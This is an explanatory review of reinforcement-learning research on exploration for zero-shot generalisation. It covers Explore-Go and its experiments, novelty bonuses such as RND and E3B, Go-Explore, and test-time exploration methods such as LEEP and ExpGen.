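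Whether Explore-Go needs a separate exploration agent depends on the main algorithm. The DQN agent in Four Rooms learns two sets of values, Q for the task's reward and U for the bonus. In the main phase, it takes the action with the highest Q + βU, where β = 0.01. In the exploration phase, it takes the action with the highest U, which requires no further training.

PPO adds the bonus to the task's reward and learns a single policy for the sum, so it has no separate exploration policy. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained a second agent on the bonus alone, using the exploration data that the main agent discards. This requires more computation but no extra interaction with the environment. The second agent can train on separate hardware, so it need not slow down the experiment.

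### Bonuses for images

Exact counts are of little use when nearly every observation is new. Random network distillation (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced, replaces the count with a prediction error. It uses two neural networks that each turn an observation into a list of numbers. The first, f̄, has random weights that never change. The second, f, trains on the observations the agent has encountered and learns to reproduce the first network's output. The bonus is the squared error,

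b(s) = ‖f(s) − f̄(s)‖²

The error tends to be small for observations like those in the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. With this bonus, Burda and colleagues trained an agent without human demonstrations that outperformed the average human in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards.

Random initial weights also make the bonus uneven. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) points out that early in training, some states get much larger bonuses than others even though the agent has equally little experience of all of them. It proposes predicting a distribution of random networks instead of a single one.

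Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, introduced E3B, a different method that extends episodic counts to images. In their example, a household robot's camera also records moving trees, a clock and a television. Each image is unique, so the episodic count is always 1 and therefore uninformative. The same problem arose in MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon tasks based on the game NetHack, because its observations include a time counter. NovelD, an earlier method that relies on episodic counts, failed completely there until the researchers made it count only selected features.

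E3B first learns which features to use. It trains a network to guess the agent's action from the observations before and after it. Trees outside the window don't help with this guess, so the network has little reason to represent them. If φ(s) is the resulting list of features, written as a vector, the bonus at step t is

b(sₜ) = φ(sₜ)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(sₜ), where C = Σᵢ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the earlier states in the same episode. I is the identity matrix, and the small constant λ ensures that C is invertible. C records which combinations of features the agent has already encountered, and the bonus is high when the new state's features differ from them.

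If every state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the formula reduces to 1/(n + λ), where n is the number of earlier visits in the episode. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives 10 for the first visit, about 0.91 for the second and about 0.48 for the third. When states have overlapping features, a visit to one counts partly as a visit to the others, so the method also works when no observation occurs twice.

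These bonuses can distort the task when the agent that receives them also has to solve it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that adding E3B or NovelD to the reward may change which policy is optimal. Using a bonus only in Explore-Go's first phase avoids this problem, because the exploration policy doesn't have to solve the task. However, the PPO agent in Four Rooms still has a small bonus in its own reward.

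### Why single-environment bonuses can fail

RND is a global bonus because it compares each observation with everything the agent has encountered in training, while E3B is episodic because it starts afresh in every episode. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) tests when each kind works.

In the first experiment, an agent had to cross a series of rooms with lava walls and received a reward only at the goal. Both bonuses depended on how often the agent had visited its current coordinates. The global bonus was 1/√N, where N is the visit count, and the episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit in an episode and 0 afterwards. The researchers varied the number of training maps and averaged the reward over five runs.

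| Training maps | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

With one map, the global bonus leads the agent to one region after another until it finds the goal. With many maps, the agent may use up the novelty of the top left corner on maps where that corner is empty. When a later map has its goal there, the agent no longer has an incentive to visit that corner.

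An episodic bonus has the opposite weakness. Suppose a single map has many corridors, only one corridor leads to a reward, and an episode is just long enough to cross one. The episodic bonus is the same in every corridor, so the agent has no reason to try a different one in the next episode. A global bonus gradually runs out in the corridors the agent has visited, which pushes the agent towards the others. In a similar MiniHack task with one fixed map, the global bonus scored 0.96 and the episodic bonus 0.10.

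The number of maps alone doesn't decide which bonus works. Let ψ(s) be the feature that a bonus counts, such as the agent's coordinates. For each context c, Henaff and colleagues define the value of a feature z as

V_c(z) = the lowest optimal value V*(s) among the reachable states in context c with ψ(s) = z

A global bonus should work if V_c(z) is similar in every context, because a feature that is promising in one context is then promising in the others. This isn't true of coordinates when the goal moves, but it can be true of the messages MiniHack displays, since a message that a door has opened indicates progress on any map. When the researchers counted messages instead of coordinates in the lava rooms, the global bonus scored 0.99 even with unlimited maps.

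Multiplying the two bonuses worked in all four combinations of task and feature tested, with scores from 0.83 to 0.99. Adding them is less effective, probably because the global bonus shrinks during training while the episodic one doesn't, so the episodic bonus comes to dominate the sum. Multiplying preserves the relative differences in the global bonus however small it gets. However, in Habitat, a realistic simulator of indoor spaces, E3B alone explored better than its product with RND.

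Explore-Go's count bonus in Four Rooms is such a product. It also counts whole states, including the doorways and the goal, so visiting a corner in one layout doesn't lower the bonus for that corner in another. Counting whole states is practical with 200 small layouts, but not with an endless supply of new ones, because exact states would rarely recur.

The Procgen version relied on RND alone. *Explore-Go* suggests that this exploration policy may have performed poorly, and cites earlier evidence that bonuses from single-environment research can fail when levels vary. The results of Henaff and colleagues make this plausible but don't prove it, because most of their experiments measured whether a bonus helped the agent solve its task, whereas Explore-Go needs the exploration phase to end in varied and useful places.

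### Earlier work on starting states

The idea that varied starts help learning is much older than Explore-Go. Reinforcement learning theory has a standard assumption, called exploring starts, that every combination of state and action has some chance of beginning an episode. The agent then can't miss part of the environment just because its policy never goes there. In 2002, Kakade and Langford showed that, under certain conditions, learning from a more uniform starting distribution improves performance even from the original starts. But their result doesn't give a practical way to create such a distribution when the set of states is unknown.

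Tavakoli, Levdik and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Restart Distributions*, used the agent's memory for this purpose, storing states from earlier episodes and restarting PPO from some of them. They chose these states at random, by how badly the agent had predicted their value, or from the episodes with the highest returns. About 10% of all interactions came from these restarts. In a task where a robot arm had to throw a ball into a goal, ordinary PPO learned nothing useful in 80% of runs, while PPO with restarts from its best episodes learned in all 42 runs. The experiment included only runs where the ball hit the goal by chance early on, so it shows that restarts help the agent exploit a rare success but doesn't show whether they help it find one.

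Tavakoli and colleagues also explain a risk of changing the starting distribution. In a lookup table, learning about one state doesn't affect the entry for another, so extra starts don't change the best policy for the original ones. A neural network has limited capacity, and training gives more weight to the states the agent visits more often, so improving its estimates in new states can make its estimates in the original ones worse. Tavakoli and colleagues recommend using a sufficiently large network and continuing to train from the original starts as well. Explore-Go keeps the original starts, but with K = 50 the new ones make up a much larger part of training than in their experiments.

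Their method requires a simulator that can jump to a stored state, as does Lan and colleagues' Self-Trajectory Augmentation. Explore-Go needs only ordinary resets because the agent travels to each new starting state itself, which takes extra steps.

### Go-Explore

Explore-Go's name reverses that of Go-Explore, a method developed for games with very rare rewards. In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argued that agents with novelty bonuses often fail in two ways. In detachment, an agent abandons a promising area and can't find its way back, because it has already used up the bonuses along the path. In derailment, random actions knock the agent off course before it can return to a distant state.

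Go-Explore keeps an archive of the situations it has found and how to reach them. It can keep the archive manageable by treating screens as the same if they look alike when shrunk to 11 by 8 grey pixels. It repeatedly picks an entry, returns there without exploring, and then explores from that point. The easiest way to return is to reset the simulator to the stored state. A later phase uses imitation learning to turn the best trajectories into a policy that copes with randomness. Without game-specific knowledge, Go-Explore averaged 43,763 points in Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best.

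Go-Explore returns first so that the agent can find states and rewards it hasn't found yet, whereas Explore-Go explores first so that the agent practises the task from unfamiliar places.

*Explore-Go* suggests that a later method in the Go-Explore tradition could make its exploration phase more efficient. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses a world model to predict where the agent will end up if it pursues a given goal, and how much it could discover from there. The agent pursues the most promising goal for half the episode and explores for the rest. Neither paper on Explore-Go tested this combination.

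### The closest precedent

Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) had already alternated between an exploration policy and a task policy in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, so that a robotic hand could learn without a person resetting the objects after each attempt. When they trained a simulated hand continuously to move an object to a goal, it did well during training but poorly from other starting positions. They think the hand stayed near the goal once it had succeeded, so training covered little else.

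Zhu and colleagues trained a perturbation controller, which used an RND bonus to seek out unfamiliar states. Earlier researchers had instead trained a second policy to return the robot to a fixed starting state. The task policy and the perturbation controller took turns, each acting for the same fixed number of steps. The task policy learned with SAC, an off-policy algorithm. The full system also trained a separate network to compress the camera images. On a physical robot hand, a version without that network learned to turn a valve after 17 hours and to move beads along a rod after 5 hours, and it succeeded from nearly all the starting positions tested.

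Zhu and colleagues' method is very similar to Explore-Go, but its purpose and tests differ. They wanted the robot to perform one task from any position, and they tested it only from reachable positions. Explore-Go runs within ordinary episodes, varies the length of the exploration phase and aims to improve performance in unreachable contexts.

Explore-Go's main contribution is to apply three existing ideas to zero-shot generalisation: novelty bonuses, varied starting states, and the use of an exploration policy to produce those states. Weltevrede and colleagues argue that practising from states the agent can reach can also help it in contexts it could never have reached. They describe Explore-Go as the first method they know of that explicitly uses exploration to improve generalisation and works with on-policy algorithms. VSOP comes close to this description, but it combines exploration with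 other changes, whereas Explore-Go leaves the main learning algorithm unchanged.

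## What have the experiments with Explore-Go shown?

Explore-Go raised test returns in unreachable contexts on two navigation tasks, Four Rooms and a first-person labyrinth. It made little difference in most Procgen games, and its results on simulated robots were uneven. The Delft researchers who developed the method ran all of these experiments. Between 2024 and 2026 they revised both the experiments and their explanation of why the method works.

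### How the explanation changed

In June 2024, *Explore-Go* attributed better generalisation to training on more of the reachable states. Four months later, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024), in *Training on more Reachable Tasks for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the agent had to attempt the task from the extra states, not just visit them, so that each one became a new reachable context, or "task" in their vocabulary. In the abstract, they attributed the improvement to these extra tasks "and not the increased exploration". They also warned that training on even a few samples with incorrect targets could do harm.

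The experiment that added random transitions to a DQN agent's replay buffer did not support that warning. The value estimates became less accurate, but the test return rose slightly. In a version of the work that NeurIPS listed in 2025, Weltevrede and colleagues wrote that extra states help generalisation, while inaccurate values for those states should hurt it. They argued that Explore-Go does well because it adds states while keeping the values accurate. They keep this explanation in their 2026 paper in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, but now call their evidence for it indirect.

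| Version | Proposed reason for better generalisation | Test environments |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Training on more reachable states | Coloured cross, Procgen |
| October 2024 | Attempting the task from more reachable states | Coloured cross, small Four Rooms, simulated robots |
| 2025 and 2026 | Training on more states with accurate values | Coloured cross, larger Four Rooms, ViZDoom, simulated robots |

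### Procgen

The June 2024 experiments compared ordinary PPO with PPO plus Explore-Go on all 16 Procgen games. The agents trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps, and the researchers tested them on 100 levels drawn at random from the full distribution. Each method ran five times per game. A separate agent with an RND bonus did the exploring, and K was 200 in every game.

| Test score with Explore-Go | Games |
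|---|---|
| No clear difference | 11 |
| Possibly worse | 2 (Chaser, Ninja) |
| Possibly better | 3 (BigFish, Plunder, StarPilot) |

The researchers judged these differences from learning curves and described them cautiously. With five runs per game and 16 comparisons, a few of the apparent differences could be due to chance. The abstract of *Explore-Go* states that the method can improve generalisation on Procgen, but the conclusion more fairly calls the results mixed.

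The researchers suspected that their exploration agent was not very good. In BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, other objects move on their own, so an agent that hardly moves still ends the exploration phase in a new situation. In a game where little changes unless the agent acts, a poor explorer would leave the main agent close to where it started, with fewer steps left to learn from. This would explain why Explore-Go did nothing but slow training in many of the games.

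They did not test this explanation, which would have required measuring how varied the new starting states were or repeating the experiment with a better explorer. The loss of training data could explain some of the results by itself. With K = 200, a main agent that needs 100 steps to finish a level trains on only about half of the 25 million steps. Two hundred levels may also be too few for most of these games, however thoroughly the agent explores each one. BigFish and StarPilot are among the games where EDE, the uncertainty-based method of Jiang and colleagues, did best, so wider experience may be more useful there.

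None of the later versions lists Procgen among its benchmarks, so readers can't compare the current version with the many methods that have published Procgen scores. In their discussion of limitations, Weltevrede and colleagues describe the benchmarks they used as "challenging generalization problems, not necessarily difficult exploration problems". That description is consistent with a weak explorer having caused the Procgen results, but it leaves open whether Explore-Go works in environments that are hard to explore.

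### A small Four Rooms grid

In October 2024, the researchers turned to environments where random actions explore well enough. Their version of Four Rooms was a 9 by 9 grid with 3 by 3 rooms and 40 training contexts. In each layout, the agent can stand in 39 cells before reaching the goal and face four ways in each, which makes 156 states. If all the layouts differ, the agent can reach about 6,200 states in total.

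Weltevrede and colleagues set the exploration phase to up to 60 random actions after watching a random agent wander around the grid. They erred on the high side because extra actions waste steps, but too few would lead to no new starting points. They combined Explore-Go with DQN and PPO (50 runs each) and SAC (100 runs). With all three algorithms, Explore-Go achieved higher returns in 120 unreachable contexts, while training returns stayed much the same.

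They then compared Explore-Go with TEE, the part of EDE that gives parallel workers different amounts of exploration. In this version, each of ten workers kept a fixed probability of acting at random:

εᵢ = (i / 9)^α, for workers i = 0, 1, …, 9

With the chosen α = 0.1, worker 0 never acted at random, worker 1 did so 80% of the time, and the others did so even more often. The researchers picked this value because it produced the most exploration, and treated it as an upper bound on what TEE could achieve. This choice is questionable because the setting that explores most may not generalise best.

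The TEE agent tried more of the possible state-action pairs than the Explore-Go agent and had more varied data in its buffer. It also chose the optimal action in a larger share of the reachable states. But the Explore-Go agent scored higher in both the reachable and the unreachable test contexts.

An agent can act correctly in more reachable states and still do worse in reachable contexts, because it has to act well all the way to the goal. Suppose there are ten separate routes of ten states each, and a single mistake gets the agent stuck. An agent that makes one mistake on every route acts correctly in 90 of the 100 states but never reaches the goal. Another agent that is wrong everywhere on two routes and correct everywhere else acts correctly in only 80 states but completes eight routes.

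Weltevrede and colleagues concluded that generalisation depends on when the agent explores and on how many reachable tasks it can solve optimally. The second claim is nearly true by definition for reachable contexts, because the test consists of reachable tasks. For unreachable contexts, it is based on a correlation across three kinds of agent in one small environment.

### A larger Four Rooms grid

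The 2026 experiments used 200 training contexts and 200 unreachable test contexts, apparently on the standard grid of 19 by 19 cells. Each layout on that grid has about 1,000 states, so the training contexts have about 200,000 in total. The agents explored with count-based bonuses and trained for eight million steps, with 20 runs per method.

Explore-Go raised the test return of both DQN and PPO, but it made both learn more slowly, and PPO ended with a lower training return than it had without Explore-Go. Since PPO did better in the test despite doing worse in training, it must have learned something that carries over more easily. This makes the PPO result more informative than EDE's gains on Procgen, which often came with better training scores. The researchers published the Explore-Go results as learning curves with 95% confidence intervals and gave no table of final returns.

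In a separate test with DQN and PPO, performance varied only moderately with K, dropping when K was very small or very large. Weltevrede and colleagues ran this test only in Four Rooms, so it doesn't show whether K = 200 suited the very different games in Procgen.

### More exploration, but less accurate values

The researchers next asked whether a DQN agent could get the same benefit just by exploring more. They tried DQN with a much larger exploration weight (β = 0.5 instead of 0.01) and TEE with 50 workers, this time using the count-based bonus instead of random actions. With the settings they chose, the TEE workers' weights ranged from about 0.45 down to 0.03, so even the least exploratory worker weighted novelty about three times as heavily as ordinary DQN did.

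Because they could list every reachable state, they could track three quantities during training:

- the share of all reachable state-action pairs that the agent had tried so far
- the share of reachable states currently in the replay buffer
- the network's value error compared with the true optimal values, averaged over all reachable states

TEE tried more state-action pairs than Explore-Go but generalised worse. Its value error was also clearly higher and fell only slowly to about the level of ordinary DQN. Raising β to 0.5 made DQN explore more and store more varied states in its buffer, but its values did not become more accurate, and it learned more slowly and generalised worse than Explore-Go. Judging from the scale of the published plot, no agent's buffer ever held half of the reachable states, although its capacity of 500,000 transitions was enough for all of them.

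Weltevrede and colleagues conclude that generalisation appears to depend on both how much the agent explores and how accurate its value estimates are. The comparison shows that coverage alone is a poor predictor of test performance. It gives weaker support to the claim about accuracy, because Explore-Go differs from the other methods in more than value error. Its main agent starts from more places, practises whole attempts at the task from there, and explores little while doing so. This practice would probably make the agent's value estimates more accurate, but it could also improve generalisation in some other way, with the low value error only a side effect.

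In the October 2024 experiments, TEE chose the right action in more of the reachable states than Explore-Go did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that TEE generalised worse because it had learned the wrong things. The 2026 paper reports value error instead of the share of optimal actions, but a network can have inaccurate values and still pick the right actions, for example if it underestimates every value by 0.2. Inaccurate values might harm the network's internal features even when the actions are right, but neither set of experiments tested this. The two versions of TEE also explored in different ways, so the earlier finding might not hold in the larger grid.

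In both versions of the work, the researchers also tried storing the exploration phase's transitions in the DQN agent's buffer instead of discarding them. Although this let the agent learn from every step it took, it lowered test returns both times and also raised the value error in the larger grid.

Besides inaccurate targets, another possible cause is the curse of diversity that Lin and colleagues found in Atari games. With K = 50, more than half of a trained agent's new data could come from a policy that isn't trying to reach the goal.

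### A first-person labyrinth

The most demanding test of Explore-Go so far uses ViZDoom, a research platform built on the shooting game Doom. In the scenario My Way Home, the agent walks through a labyrinth looking for a green vest and sees only what is in front of it. The original scenario always puts the vest in the same place, but the researchers put it in one of four places during training and one of 14 others in the test. The agent cannot move the vest, so every test context is unreachable.

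The main agent used APPO with a recurrent network, and a second agent explored using an E3B bonus. The main agent trained on only ten combinations of starting position, direction and vest location, for 500 million frames. Over 20 runs, Weltevrede and colleagues found that APPO did about equally well in training with and without Explore-Go, but got significantly higher test returns with it.

This shows that Explore-Go can work outside small grids, with a camera view and an on-policy algorithm. Tuning is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers used the default settings of existing software for APPO and published settings for the exploration agent. They set K to slightly less than half the length of an episode.

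The test is less novel than the word "unreachable" suggests, though. The labyrinth is the same in every context, and until the vest comes into view, the agent sees only corridors and rooms that it could also have seen in training. In Four Rooms, by contrast, the new doorways and goal are visible in every image. Part of the gain in ViZDoom may therefore come simply from practising in more of the labyrinth. An agent that trained mainly on a few routes to four locations could easily get lost on the way to a fifth, and starting from all over the labyrinth would help it learn the layout.

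The researchers did not measure coverage or value error in ViZDoom, where they could not list every state as they had in Four Rooms. The experiment therefore supports the method but does not help decide between the explanations. They also do not say whether each run had its own ten training contexts. If all 20 runs shared the same ten, the confidence intervals would not show how much the result depends on which ten were chosen.

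### Simulated robots

The remaining experiments use the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its tip to a target, and in Finger Turn, a robot finger must turn a hinged object until the object's tip points at a target. The target's location changes between contexts and the robot can't move it, so contexts with new targets are unreachable.

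Researchers normally train on the full range of starting positions in these tasks. Weltevrede and colleagues instead trained the agent in each run on its own small set of contexts and tested it on 100 episodes from the full range. Some agents used SAC and received a short list of numbers describing the robot and the target, while others used RAD and received images.

The researchers reported these experiments in October 2024 and again in 2026, and the later description is more cautious.

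| Task and input | Training contexts per run | October 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Turn and Reacher, state description | 5 | Improvement (10 runs) | Slight advantage of "questionable significance" (30 runs) |
| Finger Turn, images | 30 | Improvement (10 runs) | Significant improvement (10 runs) |
| Reacher, images | 30 | Improvement (10 runs) | No clear improvement claimed (10 runs) |

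With state descriptions as input, Explore-Go appeared to help across 10 runs, but the gain became doubtful with 30 runs. Smaller details of the set-up may also have changed, but the simplest explanation is that the original gain was partly luck. This is a reason for caution about other results based on few runs, including those on Procgen (five runs per game) and on Finger Turn with images (ten runs). The best evidence that Explore-Go helps SAC still comes from the small Four Rooms grid, where the researchers ran it 100 times.

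The difference between images and state descriptions would fit implicit data augmentation, since an image contains many more misleading patterns than a short list of numbers. It also suggests that exploration can help an agent that already trains on cropped images. But a clear gain on only one of the two tasks is weak evidence, and the agents that used images also trained on six times as many contexts.

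Weltevrede and colleagues also tried two movement tasks, Cheetah Run and Walker Walk, in which all contexts are reachable from one another. Agents trained on five contexts did as well in testing as in training, with or without Explore-Go. Since there was no generalisation gap, the researchers left these tasks out of their main results.

### How fair were the comparisons?

Explore-Go takes extra steps in the environment during its exploration phase, and the 2026 paper counts these steps in every comparison. The main agent therefore trained on less data than the baseline and still generalised better. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that the gain must then come from better data rather than more data. Computation was not always equal, because PPO and APPO needed a second agent to explore.

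Tuning doesn't seem to have favoured Explore-Go either. In the larger Four Rooms grid, the researchers tuned five settings each for ordinary DQN and PPO, including the learning rate and the exploration weight β. They reused the best baseline settings for Explore-Go and tuned only K. For TEE, they tried nine further combinations of its two settings.

The winning settings were chosen by testing the agents in a separate set of unreachable contexts, called validation contexts, and the final tests used new random seeds and yet another set of unreachable contexts. This avoids tuning on the test contexts, but it assumes the designer has extra layouts. Someone with only 200 layouts would have to hold some back or tune without them. Every method in this comparison relied on the extra layouts, so having them affects the absolute scores more than the differences between methods.

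In the search, the best exploration weight for both DQN and PPO was 0.01, the lowest of the four values tried. The researchers don't discuss this result, but it means the settings that generalised best had the least novelty-seeking in the main agent, which agrees with the poor result for β = 0.5. Since 0.01 was at the edge of the range, an even lower weight might have improved the baselines.

A more serious gap is that nobody has compared Explore-Go with the full version of EDE. Weltevrede and colleagues tested only EDE's TEE component because they wanted to separate the effect of exploring continuously from that of exploring better. This is reasonable for studying a mechanism, but it left out the ensemble and the uncertainty estimates, which had contributed more to EDE's Procgen results than TEE had. The 2025 version of their paper described TEE as the previous state of the art, but the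 2026 version more accurately calls it a component of EDE.

### Objections to the claims

Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had already linked varied starting states to better generalisation, but they argue that their own result is more specific. Domain randomisation, for instance, improves generalisation by creating new training contexts that the agent could not have reached by itself. Other researchers studied how well a network estimates values for states that lie between those it has trained on. Explore-Go adds only starting states from environments that the agent was already training in, yet the agent still performs better in environments that it could never have reached.

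It is less clear how far these results extend beyond tasks about reaching a target. In Four Rooms, ViZDoom, Reacher and Finger Turn, the agent succeeds by getting itself or an object to the right place. Exploring doesn't make these tasks impossible, so almost any state is a sensible starting point. In a game with limited ammunition or fragile objects, an exploring agent might use up what it needs or break something, and the main agent would then practise from positions where it can't succeed. Weltevrede and colleagues believe that Explore-Go can help in many kinds of environment, but concede that they demonstrated it mostly in tasks about reaching a target.

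They also concede that they did not systematically compare exploration policies. They suggest future work on which starting states would be ideal for generalisation and how exploration could produce them.

### Independent evidence

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have published a replication of Explore-Go or a study that uses it and reports how well it worked. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) mentions what appears to be Explore-Go in its survey of earlier work and suggests viewing the exploration phase as implicit regularisation, which means anything that discourages a network from overfitting without an explicit penalty.

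The researchers have published their code, and a single run in the larger Four Rooms grid takes about two hours on one consumer graphics card. Repeating the comparison between DQN, Explore-Go, TEE and DQN with more exploration, with 20 runs each, would take about 160 hours, or roughly a week. A ViZDoom run takes about four hours and a robot run about 13.

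## Can an agent explore its way out of trouble after deployment?

Explore-Go explores only during training, so at test time the agent follows its learned policy even if that policy keeps failing. Other researchers assume that the agent will still make some mistakes however well it trains, and let it explore during the test episode to recover from them. This can still count as zero-shot generalisation, because the agent's networks don't change and it only acts differently when it is unsure.

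### Seeing the map but misreading it

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) made the theoretical case for this approach in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a hand-drawn map or peek through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours using the map. In a new zoo, the robot may misread the map, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, peeking would have been better. The map shows everything the robot needs, but the robot trained in a limited number of zoos and hasn't learned to read every map.

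Ghosh and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. Let D be the agent's training data, and let P(M | D) be the probability that M is the true environment given those data. M here covers all contexts, including those the agent hasn't seen. Many versions of M fit the training contexts equally well but differ in the others. In what Ghosh and colleagues call the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins by drawing one M from P(M | D). The agent observes its state in M but isn't told which M it is in. The return of a policy π is then

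J_po(π) = the average of J_M(π) over environments M drawn from P(M | D)

where J_M(π) is the policy's return in M. If the agent's initial beliefs about possible environments are correct, this equals the return it should expect at test time. The best policy for new contexts is therefore the best policy for a partly hidden problem, even when every observation is complete.

The best policy for a partly hidden problem usually needs memory, because earlier events in the episode are evidence about which environment the agent is in. Without memory, the best policy may have to randomise its actions. Standard algorithms that treat the problem as an ordinary MDP aim for a policy with neither memory nor randomness, because an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state.

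### Guessing the same wrong answer twenty times

To demonstrate the problem, Ghosh and colleagues turned image classification into a reinforcement learning task. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses which of ten categories it belongs to. A correct guess ends the episode. After a wrong guess, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 times.

A DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures learned to give one fixed answer to each picture. When that answer was wrong for a new picture, the agent repeated it until time ran out. The replay buffer contained every possible guess for every training picture, so poor exploration in training can't explain this failure. Two variants matched the agent's performance in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked through the categories from most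 to least likely.

Suppose that, given the training data, a new picture has a 64% chance of being a shirt and a 36% chance of being a coat.

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess shirt | 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 |
| Pick either at random each time | 1.0 |
| Guess shirt 57% of the time and coat 43% | 0.96 |
| Guess shirt, then coat | 0.36 |

The third strategy is the best one for an agent without memory. If such an agent guesses label y with probability π(y), it makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average when y is correct. The average over labels is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of y's likelihood, which here gives a ratio of 0.8 to 0.6. The last strategy does far better because the agent remembers its wrong guesses and never repeats them.

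Ghosh and colleagues also prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every possible environment and still do very badly on average. Suppose an agent can stay put for a reward of 0 or switch. Switching gives a reward of 1 in environment A and −c in environment B, which has probability ε. Always switching then earns 1 − (c + 1)ε per step on average. With ε = 0.01 and c = 199, this policy is optimal with 99% probability but loses 1 point per step on average, while acting at random loses only half a point. The average loss from always switching grows without limit as c increases.

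Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain. Suppose it must make ten left-or-right choices in a row, the goal is equally likely to be at the far left or the far right, and a wrong path leads back to the start. An agent that always takes the same path never reaches the goal in at least half of the cases. One that picks a direction at random at the first choice and then keeps to it succeeds on half its attempts. If it also has a 10% chance of a mistake at each later choice, its success rate drops to 19%. If it makes every choice at random, it succeeds on average once in 1,024 attempts.

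Keshari's comparison of sampling actions with always taking the most probable one is consistent with this. After 8 million training steps, PPO agents in heist finished about 29% of new levels when sampling and about 5% when taking the most probable action, though even 29% is no better than random play. In fruitbot, however, agents scored higher when taking the most probable action (25.8) than when sampling (22.9).

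### LEEP: random where the policies disagree

Computing P(M | D) is impractical when observations are images, so Ghosh and colleagues developed an approximation called Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP (LEEP). It trains four PPO policies, each on its own random sample of the training levels, drawn with replacement. Each sample stands in for one environment that the agent might be in. At test time, LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

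π(a | s) = maxᵢ πᵢ(a | s) / Σ_a′ maxᵢ πᵢ(a′ | s)

If all four policies are certain that the agent should go left, it goes left. If three are certain it should go left and one is certain it should go right, it goes each way half the time. Averaging the policies would make the agent go right only 25% of the time, and a version of LEEP that averaged them scored lower on new levels.

During training, LEEP also penalises each policy for differing from the combined policy. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. In the example, a policy that is certain of left has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, from the even split. The penalty shrinks if that policy becomes less certain or if the policies come to agree. On new levels of the Procgen game maze, an ensemble without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP.

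Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels and five runs each. LEEP clearly beat PPO in maze, heist and dodgeball and matched it in bigfish. LEEP's four policies together used no more environment steps than one PPO agent. With only 50 training levels in maze, PPO's test score fell during training until it was below the untrained network's, while LEEP avoided this decline.

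LEEP has no memory, so it can't rule out an action that has already failed. It also explores only by acting at random, which is a slow way to search a maze.

### ExpGen: a policy trained to explore

*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) replaces these random actions with a trained explorer. Its method, ExpGen, trains two kinds of policy separately and combines them only at test time.

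The explorer learns to maximise the entropy of the states it visits in an episode. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread, so the ideal explorer spends equal time in every state. Estimating how often an agent visits each possible image is difficult, so the method uses distances between images instead. At each step t, the explorer receives the reward

r(sₜ) = log ‖sₜ − sₜ^(k-NN)‖

where sₜ^(k-NN) is the k-th most similar image among those it has already seen in the episode. The reward is high if the current image differs from the earlier ones and low if the explorer is retracing its steps. Zisselman and colleagues use k = 2 and shrink each image to 21 by 21 pixels to save computation.

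The explorer learns with PPO and has a recurrent network, so it can remember where it has been. It ignores the game's reward and, in maze, learns to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and stops the explorer's bonuses. It therefore can't solve a level alone.

The other part is an ensemble of ten ordinary PPO policies without memory, which seek the game's reward. At each step of a test episode:

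1. Each of the ten policies picks an action.
2. If enough of them pick the same action, the agent takes it. In maze, at least six must agree.
3. If not, the explorer takes over for a random number of steps.
4. The ensemble then tries again from wherever the agent has ended up.

The length of each exploration burst is drawn from a geometric distribution with parameter 0.5, so most bursts last only a step or two. Varying the length helps prevent a particular kind of loop. If every burst lasted exactly one step, the explorer could move the agent to a neighbouring cell where the ensemble agrees on going straight back, and the agent could go back and forth until time ran out.

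### Why exploration carries over better than reward seeking

ExpGen works only if the explorer behaves sensibly in levels it has never seen. Zisselman and colleagues tested this by training agents on 200 levels of three games, either to explore or to seek the game's reward. The table gives the generalisation gap as a percentage of the training score, averaged over four runs.

| Game | Trained to explore | Trained to seek reward |
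|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The explorer had the smaller gap in 15 of the 16 Procgen games, all except ninja. Its 1.7% gap in maze is probably too low, because a second set of runs in the same paper had gaps of 7.7% with k = 2 and 13% to 20% with other values of k. These are all still well below 38.8%. The two columns measure different rewards, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the explorer also did well in absolute terms. In maze, it scored over 90% as much as a hand-written program that follows the right-hand wall.

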